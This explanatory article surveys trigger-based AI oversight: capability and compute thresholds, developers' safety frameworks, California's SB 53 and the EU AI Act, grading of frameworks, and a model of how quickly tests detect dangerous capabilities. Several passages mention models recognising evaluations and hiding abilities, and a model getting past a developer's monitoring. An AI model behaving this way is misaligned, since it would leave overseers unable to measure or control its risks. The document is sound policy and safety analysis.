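# Trigger-based oversight of AI: thresholds, evaluation gates and their enforcement

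## What a trigger is and what it needs in order to work

Trigger-based oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is regulation, or self-regulation by companies, in which a duty applies only once a stated condition is met. The condition may be a score on a test of dangerous abilities, a quantity of computing power, an accident, or an alert from software that monitors a model in use. The duty may be a report to a government office, tighter security, an inspection or a halt. The safety policies of the largest AI developers are based on such conditions, as are parts of the laws that California and the European Union have passed for the most capable models, known as frontier models.

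Other duties apply whether or not anything has happened. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, contains both kinds. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a developer must publish a transparency report with every new frontier model, and a large developer must review its safety policy at least once a year. An incident report is due only if there has been an incident. The standing duties also have a condition, since the law covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But a developer knows roughly how much computing power it is buying, whereas it has to find out whether its model could help somebody build a weapon. If nobody finds out, a duty that depends on the answer can go unmet.

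A trigger is a stated condition that brings an oversight duty or action into force when it is met. Its indicator is the quantity used to tell whether the condition has been met, such as a test score. A gate is a point in development or release that a model may not pass until a stated condition is met. For example, release is a gate if a developer must not release a model before its safeguards are ready. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a specified measure if a specified capability or event appears. A developer's safety framework is the published document that sets out its thresholds and the safeguards they require.

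### One commitment taken apart

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international-affairs think tank. The fear is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make one. Karnofsky called the ability that matters a tripwire. A more common name is capability threshold, meaning the level of a dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become due. He set it where a model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes roughly define that person as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a substantial chance as above 10 percent.

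The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. It may store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even store such a model, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

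Testers cannot directly measure whether a model has crossed that threshold. The ideal experiment would give amateurs basic equipment and the model, tell them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Since nobody can run that experiment, testers use less direct substitutes. They can set volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. They can also have a human expert play a future model over a chat channel, see which steps advice helps with most, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. The cheapest method, and the most common in 2024, is to quiz the model on chemistry and biology.

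The task used as an indicator is usually much easier than the dangerous task it stands for. A model that fails a quiz about a weapon is very unlikely to be able to help someone make one, but a pass is very little evidence that it could. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes "limit evals" for when models pass the easy tests. These are the hardest tests anyone could run in practice, such as having the model lead an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but there would be no practical way left to check, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

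A poor score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to bring out the model's best performance. This effort is called elicitation, and it matters because different prompts, extra training or better tools can reveal abilities that a first attempt missed.

Abilities also grow between tests, so the commitment needs a margin. An alert threshold is set below the capability threshold to give early warning, and the size of the gap depends on the test schedule. Anthropic's first policy, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and aimed for a sixfold margin. A model just short of the alert threshold at one test can have grown at most fourfold by the next, so it would still be below the capability threshold. This reasoning assumes that the tests happen on time and that danger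 rises smoothly with effective compute, without sudden jumps in ability.

Someone then has to decide what a score means. When Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models in 2024, it deliberately set the bar low. If a model reached it, that would lead to discussion with experts and a long review of transcripts to settle whether the danger was real or the bar too cautious. This leaves considerable discretion in deciding whether a score counts as crossing the threshold. Early company policies said that results would go to the board of directors and mentioned outside audits.

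The voluntary version mostly lacks the remaining part, a sanction for breach. Karnofsky wrote that the commitments of 2024 had little outside oversight or enforcement, and that nobody should expect them to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He looked to regulation for that. He also allowed for an escape clause, under which a developer may stop complying if a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, said that a developer using such a clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

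### What a trigger can read

Capability is one indicator among several in use.

- A compute trigger reads the number of operations (FLOP) that went into training, and a compute threshold is the number above which a rule applies to a model or its developer; *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives 10²⁵ for the EU AI Act's presumption of "systemic risk" and 10²⁶ for reporting under the former US Executive Order 14110.
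- A company-size trigger reads revenue, as when SB 53 keeps its heavier duties for developers that took more than $500 million in the preceding year.
- A capability trigger reads what a model can do, usually through test scores, as in Karnofsky's example.
- An estimated-harm trigger reads a forecast of damage, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate for each route of attack as attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success, minus the same product without AI.
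- An incident trigger reads events, such as a critical safety incident, the legal category of event that a developer must report under SB 53, normally within 15 days of discovery; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury is one instance.
- A runtime alert comes from a runtime monitor, software that reads a working model's actions or reasoning and raises an alert on set signs, for example of deception or misuse.

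Compute and revenue are fairly easy to establish but give little information about what a particular model can do. Expected harm is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it is very hard to establish. Anterola and colleagues describe the parameters of their cyberattack model as their own priors, used for illustration. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number.

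The choice of indicator affects when a trigger fires. One set of equations multiplies harm by a release factor, which is 1 for a model open to the public through an online interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for published weights. A model could therefore cross a harm threshold on the day its developer published the weights, even though the model itself had not changed. For the same reason, one model can be over OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattack, which is based on ability, and still under Google DeepMind's threshold, which is based on added harm.

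### Missed crossings and false alarms

A missed crossing occurs when the real condition is met but the trigger does not fire, and a false alarm occurs when the trigger fires without the condition being met. Weak elicitation produces missed crossings. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, shown in its reasoning or behaviour, that it is being tested, can also produce them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. False alarms can occur when a model has memorised similar problems from its training data and therefore looks more able than it is.

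Lowering the alert threshold catches more real crossings but also causes more false alarms. In 2023, METR was not sure that anyone could build tests that catch the early signs without constant false alarms. A false alarm leads to delay and some unnecessary safeguards, while a missed crossing of the weapons threshold could lead to a great many deaths. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) concludes that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, so decisions that depend on its absence need large safety margins, though better tests would allow smaller ones.

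In precautionary classification, a developer treats a model as over a threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several developers did this in 2025 and applied heightened safeguards. The practice guards against missed crossings, but it makes the record hard to interpret afterwards, because nobody learns whether the model had crossed the threshold.

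### Where the idea came from

In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025), METR's policy director Chris Painter dates the first formulation of if-then commitments to early 2023 and credits it to METR and advisers such as the researcher Paul Christiano. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, published its list of what such a policy needs: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Anthropic adopted the first company policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlights the promise to pause training or delay release whenever the company's ability to build larger models outpaced its safety procedures. The company dropped that promise in 2026. OpenAI followed with its own policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind by mid-2024. The name "if-then commitments" comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues,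 who wanted companies to make them as a stopgap until regulation was complete.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to monitor how close their models came to those thresholds, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The number of signatories later rose to twenty, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight that had not published a framework.

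Legislators then built on the companies' voluntary frameworks. The findings in SB 53 describe such frameworks as an industry best practice but add that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. The law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks. It lets them choose the capability thresholds, so the quality of the trigger still depends on the company that must obey it.

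### Why make costly measures conditional

Making a measure conditional on a trigger makes sense only when the measure is burdensome. If a quick and easy measure removes a risk, Karnofsky argued, the developer should take it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. His examples of measures that warrant a trigger are refusals that no user can talk a model out of, security that keeps determined thieves from the weights, and some assurance that a model will not seek power for itself. All of them take long preparation, and some depend on science that does not yet exist.

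Triggers were politically attractive because people who disagreed about the speed of AI progress could sign the same document. Those who expect dangerous abilities soon get strong safeguards soon, while those who think the danger remote or imaginary have to accept little beyond the tests. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted government policy to work the same way, with strict requirements that take effect automatically if AI advances fast and relax if it slows. METR makes a similar argument, on the condition that the evaluations are accurate enough. Inaccurate evaluations would favour one side, and if they missed crossed thresholds, they would favour those who wanted to carry on. Karnofsky conceded that people who see the risk as huge and imminent would probably never find the framework conservative enough. He also thought it a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents.

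Such policies were also meant to help managers prepare, because a company that has written down which safeguards it will need, and at what level of ability, can plan and hire for them. Painter has seen such policies draw staff and attention to security and safety work, because managers realise that unfinished work could delay the next model. This is an adviser's impression, but the mechanism is plausible, and it operates before any trigger fires. METR also hoped that voluntary policies would serve as practice for regulation.

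### A chain of five steps

Suppose that a model really does cross a threshold. Protection follows only if the developer tests for the ability, the test shows it, the developer declares the crossing, it puts the safeguards in place, and it keeps them up. Give each step a 90% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all five succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

so protection follows in 59% of cases. The 90% is an illustrative figure, and a real developer may do far better at one step and far worse at another.

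Treating the steps as independent is also a simplification, because one company usually carries out all five, and a company that is careless about testing may well be careless about the rest. If each step worked in 90% of cases, all five would work in 90% of cases if the failures always coincided, but in only 50% if they never did.

If the steps are independent, a perfect test would raise the chance that the whole chain works from 59% to only 66%, because the other four steps can still fail. If developers let safeguards lapse half the time and the other four steps stay at 90%, that chance drops to 33%, and a perfect test would raise it only to 36%. For the whole chain to work 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 98% of the time. Precautionary classification does not require the test to show the ability, so it gives the same 66% as a perfect test when the other four steps work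 90% of the time, but it causes more false alarms, which this calculation leaves out.

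## What the written rules make the trigger

Before a developer can test for a dangerous ability, or declare that a model has it, someone has to define what level of ability counts. Companies mostly set this level themselves, because SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both leave it to them. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached.

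### Five companies' thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the wording of twelve companies' frameworks as it stood in December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the same companies' frameworks and noted how often each company promised to retest its models and who would decide. The table shows the position of five of these companies at the end of 2025.

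| Company and version | What it tests for | What counts as a crossing | Retesting | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations | For weapons, significant help to people with basic technical training; a higher level for help to state programmes | At fixed intervals and after set growth in compute | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger safeguards; a pause in training more capable models if these fall short |
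| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | A "High" and a "Critical" level for each | Before each covered deployment; no regular interval | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattack; manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | "Critical capability levels", which for misuse turn on added harm | No regular interval | A governance review, with no body named | Recommended security levels; release safeguards that "may include" listed measures |
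| Meta | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | No regular interval | A leadership team | A halt in development if Meta cannot reduce the risk |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Quantitative thresholds that xAI "may utilize" | No regular interval | Left vague | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" the system |

(Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.)

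All five companies cover biological weapons in some form, but their wording is loose. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's is "meaningful" help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Karnofsky's tripwire was numerical, a better than 10 percent chance that the amateur succeeds. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies stated what probability of severe harm it would accept, and eight scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds.

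OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does give a number for its Critical level of self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it causes an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time such an improvement took in 2024, and if that pace lasts for several months. AI research would have been running at five times its 2024 speed for months before anyone could confirm that a model had reached this level. The framework therefore calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which has no numerical threshold.

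Two of these texts have changed or begun to change. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but a model reached that level before the update. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, news emerged that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked to Astra's approach to the threshold. Much of the document dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it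 had classified the model as Critical under the existing text.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new gates that require a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside customers. OpenAI does not appear to have published version 3 of the framework by December 2026, so the only published thresholds are still those of April 2025.

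### From a score to a decision

Under OpenAI's version 2, every covered model goes through a set of automated tests before deployment. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the highest settings and the best tools they have. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

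The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or attacks by human experts. It must weigh everything it knows, including how sound the tests were, so a score above the indicative threshold does not by itself determine the finding. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation. Stelling and colleagues point out that the leadership can also decide without the committee, and that the company's board can reverse a decision.

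The number in OpenAI's scheme is closer to an alert threshold, and the capability threshold itself is a sentence that a committee has to interpret. This discretion lets the committee avoid a false alarm when a model passes an automated test only because the test was poor. But it also lets a company explain away a true alarm, and outsiders who see only the published sentence cannot predict what the committee will decide.

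The committee also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. Version 2 covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. This includes an unchanged model if OpenAI decides to publish its weights or let customers train it further. Models used only inside the company are covered if they are agents that substantially extend what AI can do.

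### Cyberattack: four kinds of threshold and a gap

The companies measure different kinds of things for cyberattack risk. OpenAI looks at what the model can do. Its High level covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" weaknesses.

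The Critical level also has two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that a model with suitable tools can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is that a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

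At High, OpenAI must have security controls in place, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use by its own staff. The last requirement exists because a model that could get past OpenAI's monitoring could also hide other dangers from the company. At Critical, the text calls for a halt in further development until OpenAI has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The condition that triggers this halt is vague, so two careful evaluators could look at the same test results and disagree about how many systems are "many", or whether a target was hardened enough.

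Google DeepMind measures uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what the attacker already had. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The cyber threshold also depends on added harm. To apply it, an evaluator needs to know about attackers and defences as well as the model, and Anterola and colleagues had to guess those quantities.

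A model that can carry out, unaided, an attack that criminals already sell cheaply might be High for OpenAI but add too little harm to reach Google DeepMind's threshold. Another model might reach Google DeepMind's threshold but not clearly OpenAI's, because it cannot run an attack but can tell a skilled gang how to get past the one step that always stopped them. The added harm could be severe, but the model would have automated nothing, so OpenAI's committee would have to base a High finding on the general wording about bottlenecks.

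Meta bases its threshold on scenarios. In one, a fully automated attack takes over the network of a large company that follows best security practice, either in a short time or for much less than the attack would cost on the black market. The model must also "uniquely enable" the scenario. If a rival has already released a model that can do the same thing, Meta's model may no longer meet this condition, so the threshold becomes harder to reach as the field advances. Stelling and colleagues criticise the wording because it measures risk relative to existing capabilities rather than by the absolute amount of harm.

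xAI gives a quantity of damage, more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI also defines severe harm in numbers, but at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. In money, the two definitions are more than a hundredfold apart. Neither figure is something a tester can read off a model, so each company still needs an argument that connects a test score to a number of deaths.

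Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, though version 2.2 listed cyber operations among the threats it covered. Anthropic can still restrict a model that is good at hacking, but no cyber score triggers a duty under the policy, so Anthropic can't miss a threshold crossing either.

### Promises to halt

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which elements each company's policy contains. Nine of the twelve policies have capability thresholds; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. All three policies in METR's first comparison, in August 2024, had them, so some later policies took the form of a safety framework but left out its central trigger. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment, and eight do so for halting development. All twelve describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability.

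These counts show only whether a policy contains a provision, so a weak promise counts the same as a strong one. METR includes Google DeepMind among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues give its policy on putting development on hold 10 percent. They put xAI among the four best, at 50 percent, although it is not one of METR's eight, partly because the graders also accepted a promise to stop deployment. METR finds evaluation timing covered in nine policies, but seven of the twelve companies score 10 percent or less on evaluation frequency, because the graders looked for regular retesting and many companies promise only to test before release.

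No company scored above 50 percent for its promise to halt. OpenAI's promise covers development at the Critical level but not what happens to a model that customers already use. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy mentioned withdrawing a model as a last resort. Its language on deployment, a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", was softer than its language on training.

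Competition can also change what a company must do after a model crosses a threshold. Under OpenAI's version 2, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's version 2.2 had a similar clause, on the reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. That reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every company applied it, safeguards could fall step by step. OpenAI's condition about staying more protective is an attempt to prevent that.

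### Grading the documents

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI first published their study in December 2025. They broke good risk management into 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion, and firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores.

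In the 2026 revision of the study, overall scores range from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic, for version 2.2), with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent. The scores are low partly because the graders chose an aspirational standard from industries with decades of practice. The gap between the median and 54 percent is harder to excuse, because some company had already written each of the provisions needed to reach the higher score. SaferAI discloses in the study that it helped write one of the documents it graded, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24 percent.

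One criterion covers whether safeguards could fall below the required level unnoticed. A typical safeguard threshold would be a maximum rate at which users talk a model out of its refusals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind each score 50 percent on this criterion, the highest mark. Microsoft scores 10 percent, and xAI, Amazon and Magic score zero. A company can hardly notice such a fall if it has never stated the required level, and no company scored above 10 percent for setting a numerical one.

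Whether a company would notice a dangerous ability depends on other criteria, and scores on these vary more. On elicitation, OpenAI scores 90 percent and Anthropic 75, while five companies, including xAI, score zero. On frequency of testing, Anthropic scores 100 percent because it was the only company to tie its tests to both the calendar and growth in compute. Naver, which scores 10 percent overall, gets 90 for promising to retest every three months or whenever performance grows sixfold, while OpenAI gets zero. These scores are based on what companies promise in their documents. OpenAI promises thorough tests before a release but doesn't promise to repeat them on a schedule, so abilities that users discover after release could go unmeasured until the next launch.

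The companies' commitments are weakest on external checks. None of the twelve commits to letting external evaluators publish their findings without interference, and all score zero on that point.

Neither a count nor a grade can establish what a company does. A developer that ignores its own detailed document still gets a high mark, while a careful one gets a low mark if its document is short. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the customary report on a model's tests), although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. They also note that a company could set its thresholds too high to catch anything and still score well, because the grades reflect whether a threshold exists, not whether it is set at the right level. Only audits or internal records could show what a company does and whether its thresholds are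 set correctly.

### Compute as the legal trigger

The statutes use a different kind of trigger, compute, because a court has to know whether the law covers a developer before anyone has tested a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, but the developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below that threshold on other grounds. Illinois and California both use 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue.

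New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used spending on compute as its test. It counted a developer as large if the developer had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Companies therefore have to work with two systems at once. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relies on the legal compute thresholds. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework, which does not rely on those thresholds, "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

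The great advantage of compute is that a developer can work it out in advance. For an ordinary language model, the count is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the model's learned numbers and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Its training needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well over the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one, so the same model could be subject to the AI Act's duties for systemic risk and lie outside SB 53 altogether.

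An inspector can check a training-compute figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran, without testing what the model knows about weapons. A model also cannot lower the figure by underperforming on a test. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and training runs of this size cost so much that universities and small firms rarely come near the threshold.

The link between training compute and ability is looser than it was when legislators picked these numbers. Developers now let models reason for longer before they answer. This inference-time computing improves the answers but isn't counted, because it happens after training. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and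 picks up much of its ability with a fraction of the operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have put the older and generally weaker model higher.

Legislators can fix some of this. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) along with the original training run. New York's 2025 text covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Nobody has an equally simple fix for inference-time compute, since the amount depends on what each user is willing to pay for. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the efficient models, but also a growing number of harmless ones as chips get cheaper.

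Compute is still defensible as a first filter. If it flags a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing, and the capability thresholds can then separate the dangerous models from the rest. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because a developer that stays below the compute threshold may never have to write any capability thresholds.

### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, proposed regulating developers rather than individual models, with a trigger such as a developer's yearly spending on AI research and development. Much of what a regulator cares about concerns the company as a whole, including how well it guards its weights, what its staff do with unreleased models, and whether anyone can stop a launch. A company over the threshold would have to meet standards on all of this, whatever its latest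 model cost to train. It could not avoid these standards by distilling a model or by moving its spending from training to inference.

A company-based trigger also suits risks that arise before release. OpenAI's own High level for cyberattack calls for safeguards when employees use a model on a large scale. A law that applies only when a particular model goes on sale would come too late to cover that internal use.

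The main objection to a size trigger is that small companies can make dangerous models. A team of a few dozen people could take a large model whose weights are public, train it further on biology, and stay far below any plausible spending threshold. Defenders can reply that the most dangerous abilities tend to appear first at the companies that spend the most, so a size trigger covers the period when nobody yet knows how to handle them. This is plausible, but the protection ends once the abilities become cheap to copy.

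California's revenue test can also exempt a new laboratory that raises billions from investors and trains a frontier model before it has sold anything. Because the heavier duties under SB 53 apply only to developers that meet both thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, a rich company is exempt too if its model is efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold. Spending would be a better guide to what a company can build, but it is harder to audit because somebody has to decide which salaries and data centres count as AI research, and in which subsidiary.

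A company crosses a revenue or spending threshold once and then normally stays above it while its models keep improving. Crossing the threshold can put the company under supervision, but a regulator still needs a capability threshold to identify when one of those models becomes able to help somebody make a weapon.

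## Models of detecting a crossing and of obeying the rule

A capability threshold protects people only if a test detects when an AI model has crossed it and the developer then does what it promised. Too few crossings are known to measure how often either happens. Mathematical models can partly substitute for this data by showing how wide a safety margin or how large a fine would have to be under given assumptions, but the evidence for those assumptions has to come from elsewhere.

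### How far past a threshold a model can get

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place all tests for dangerous abilities on a single scale, y, where higher levels correspond to more dangerous abilities. The AI model has a true level of danger, yₜ, which nobody can observe, and it fails every test above that level. Tests below that level may or may not detect the ability they test for. The test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which tests around level y detect an ability the model has. The evaluators' estimate of the danger, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detected an ability.

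The estimate can stay at or below some level only if every test between that level and yₜ misses. Cut that range into narrow slices of width du. The tests in the slice at level u detect the ability with probability r(u) du, so they miss it with probability 1 − r(u) du. If the slices are independent, the chance that all of them miss is the product of these terms, and as the slices get narrower the product becomes

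F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to yₜ.

F is the probability that the estimate comes out at ŷ or lower. The tests reveal that the AI model has crossed a threshold y\* if the estimate is above y\*, and the probability of that is 1 − F(y\*). With a constant sensitivity r it is

1 − exp(−r × (yₜ − y\*)).

| Distance past the threshold | Chance of detection, r = 0.5 | Chance of detection, r = 2 |
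|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 22% | 63% |
| 1 unit | 39% | 86% |
| 2 units | 63% | 98% |
| 4 units | 86% | over 99% |
| 6 units | 95% | over 99% |

The chance of having detected a crossing is zero at the moment it happens, whatever the sensitivity, which is the formal case for an alert threshold. At r = 0.5, an AI model has to be about six units past a given level before there is a 95% chance that tests have detected the crossing, because exp(−0.5 × 6) ≈ 0.05. The alert threshold therefore has to be about six units below the capability threshold for tests to detect that the model has crossed it before the model reaches the capability threshold in 95% of cases.

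Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 and put the danger threshold at 5, so a margin of six units would place the alert below 0. Even an alert set at 0 would fire in time in only 92% of cases. Better tests help much more here than a lower alert threshold, since a margin of 1.5 units is enough at r = 2.

The estimate is also biased downward. With constant sensitivity, the average shortfall settles at 1/r, which is two units when r = 0.5, so an AI model at level 8 would get an average estimate of about 6.

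The lag is the time between the crossing and its detection. Suppose that danger rises by one unit per time step and that the scale ends L units above the threshold. Counting only the crossings that the tests eventually detect, Bova and colleagues' formula for the expected lag then reduces to

1/r − L × exp(−rL) / (1 − exp(−rL)).

With r = 0.5 and L = 5, the formula gives a lag of 1.55 steps, and the tests miss the crossing altogether in 8% of cases. This matches the paper, which reports a lag of 1.5 and a miss rate of just under 0.1 for the weaker of its two example test suites. The other suite is four times as sensitive, so r = 2, and the formula gives a lag of 0.5, which also matches.

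In a second example, the evaluators run out of resources for the harder tests, and sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises from 8% to exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or 41%. But the expected lag falls from 1.55 steps to 1.27, because many late detections have become misses, which don't count towards the lag. A developer that reported only how quickly it had noticed past crossings could therefore look better after cutting back its tests.

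### Which tests to pay for

The drop in sensitivity above level 6 is what one would expect if developers stop paying for new tests. Bova and colleagues simulate a market in which developers compete to release first and their spending on new tests falls quickly as commercial rewards grow. Early spending keeps the estimates accurate for a while, and their bias shrinks. Then, just past the simulated danger threshold, the AI models become too capable for the tests, leaving almost no chance of detecting the crossing. The accurate early estimates make this worse because they may lead people to think they understand the danger well.

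The simulation assumes, rather than shows, that competition causes this decline in spending. The assumption is based on earlier models of technology races and some signs from the industry, such as the short time that developers allow outside testers. The simulation adds an account of how the failure unfolds, with a long period of apparent success followed by a sudden loss of detection.

Bova and colleagues also study how to divide a limited testing budget. If evaluators spend it all on tests near the current estimate of danger, the bias grows steadily, because each estimate is too low and evaluators design the next round of tests around it. Spending it all on tests at the threshold leaves them unable to see a trend as danger approaches that level, and with no time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend a mixture. They also find that starting late is expensive, because evaluators must reach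 the same sensitivity in less time and with less idea of where on the scale to look.

Detection can also fail after the test has worked. The paper lists motivated reasoning among the barriers. Under deadline pressure, staff may dismiss a first warning as a false alarm and then design new tests to justify the dismissal. The lag is then nominally short, but nobody acts on the result, and the later tests make the estimate less reliable.

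### The time between tests

A developer that tests at intervals can also miss a crossing because it has not looked yet. If an ability doubles every D months and the tests are T months apart, the ability can grow between two tests by a factor of

2^(T/D).

If an ability doubles every four months, a figure assumed here for illustration, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in the six months between tests. Anthropic's original sixfold margin would cover that rise, provided that the ability grew in step with effective compute, but not the eightfold rise that yearly tests would allow at the same pace. An advantage of scheduling tests by growth in compute is that they automatically become more frequent when a company scales up faster.

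The delay caused by the interval between tests adds to the delay caused by their limited sensitivity. Suppose one unit of danger corresponds to one doubling, so danger rises by 1.5 units in the six months between tests. If an AI model crosses the capability threshold just after a test, it will be 1.5 units past it at the next one, and tests with r = 0.5 will detect the crossing in only 53% of cases. After another six months the figure is 78%, so about one in five such crossings would still be unnoticed after a year of testing on schedule. To detect 95% of crossings in time, the alert threshold would have to be 7.5 units below the capability threshold instead of six, because the last test may come up to 1.5 units before the crossing.

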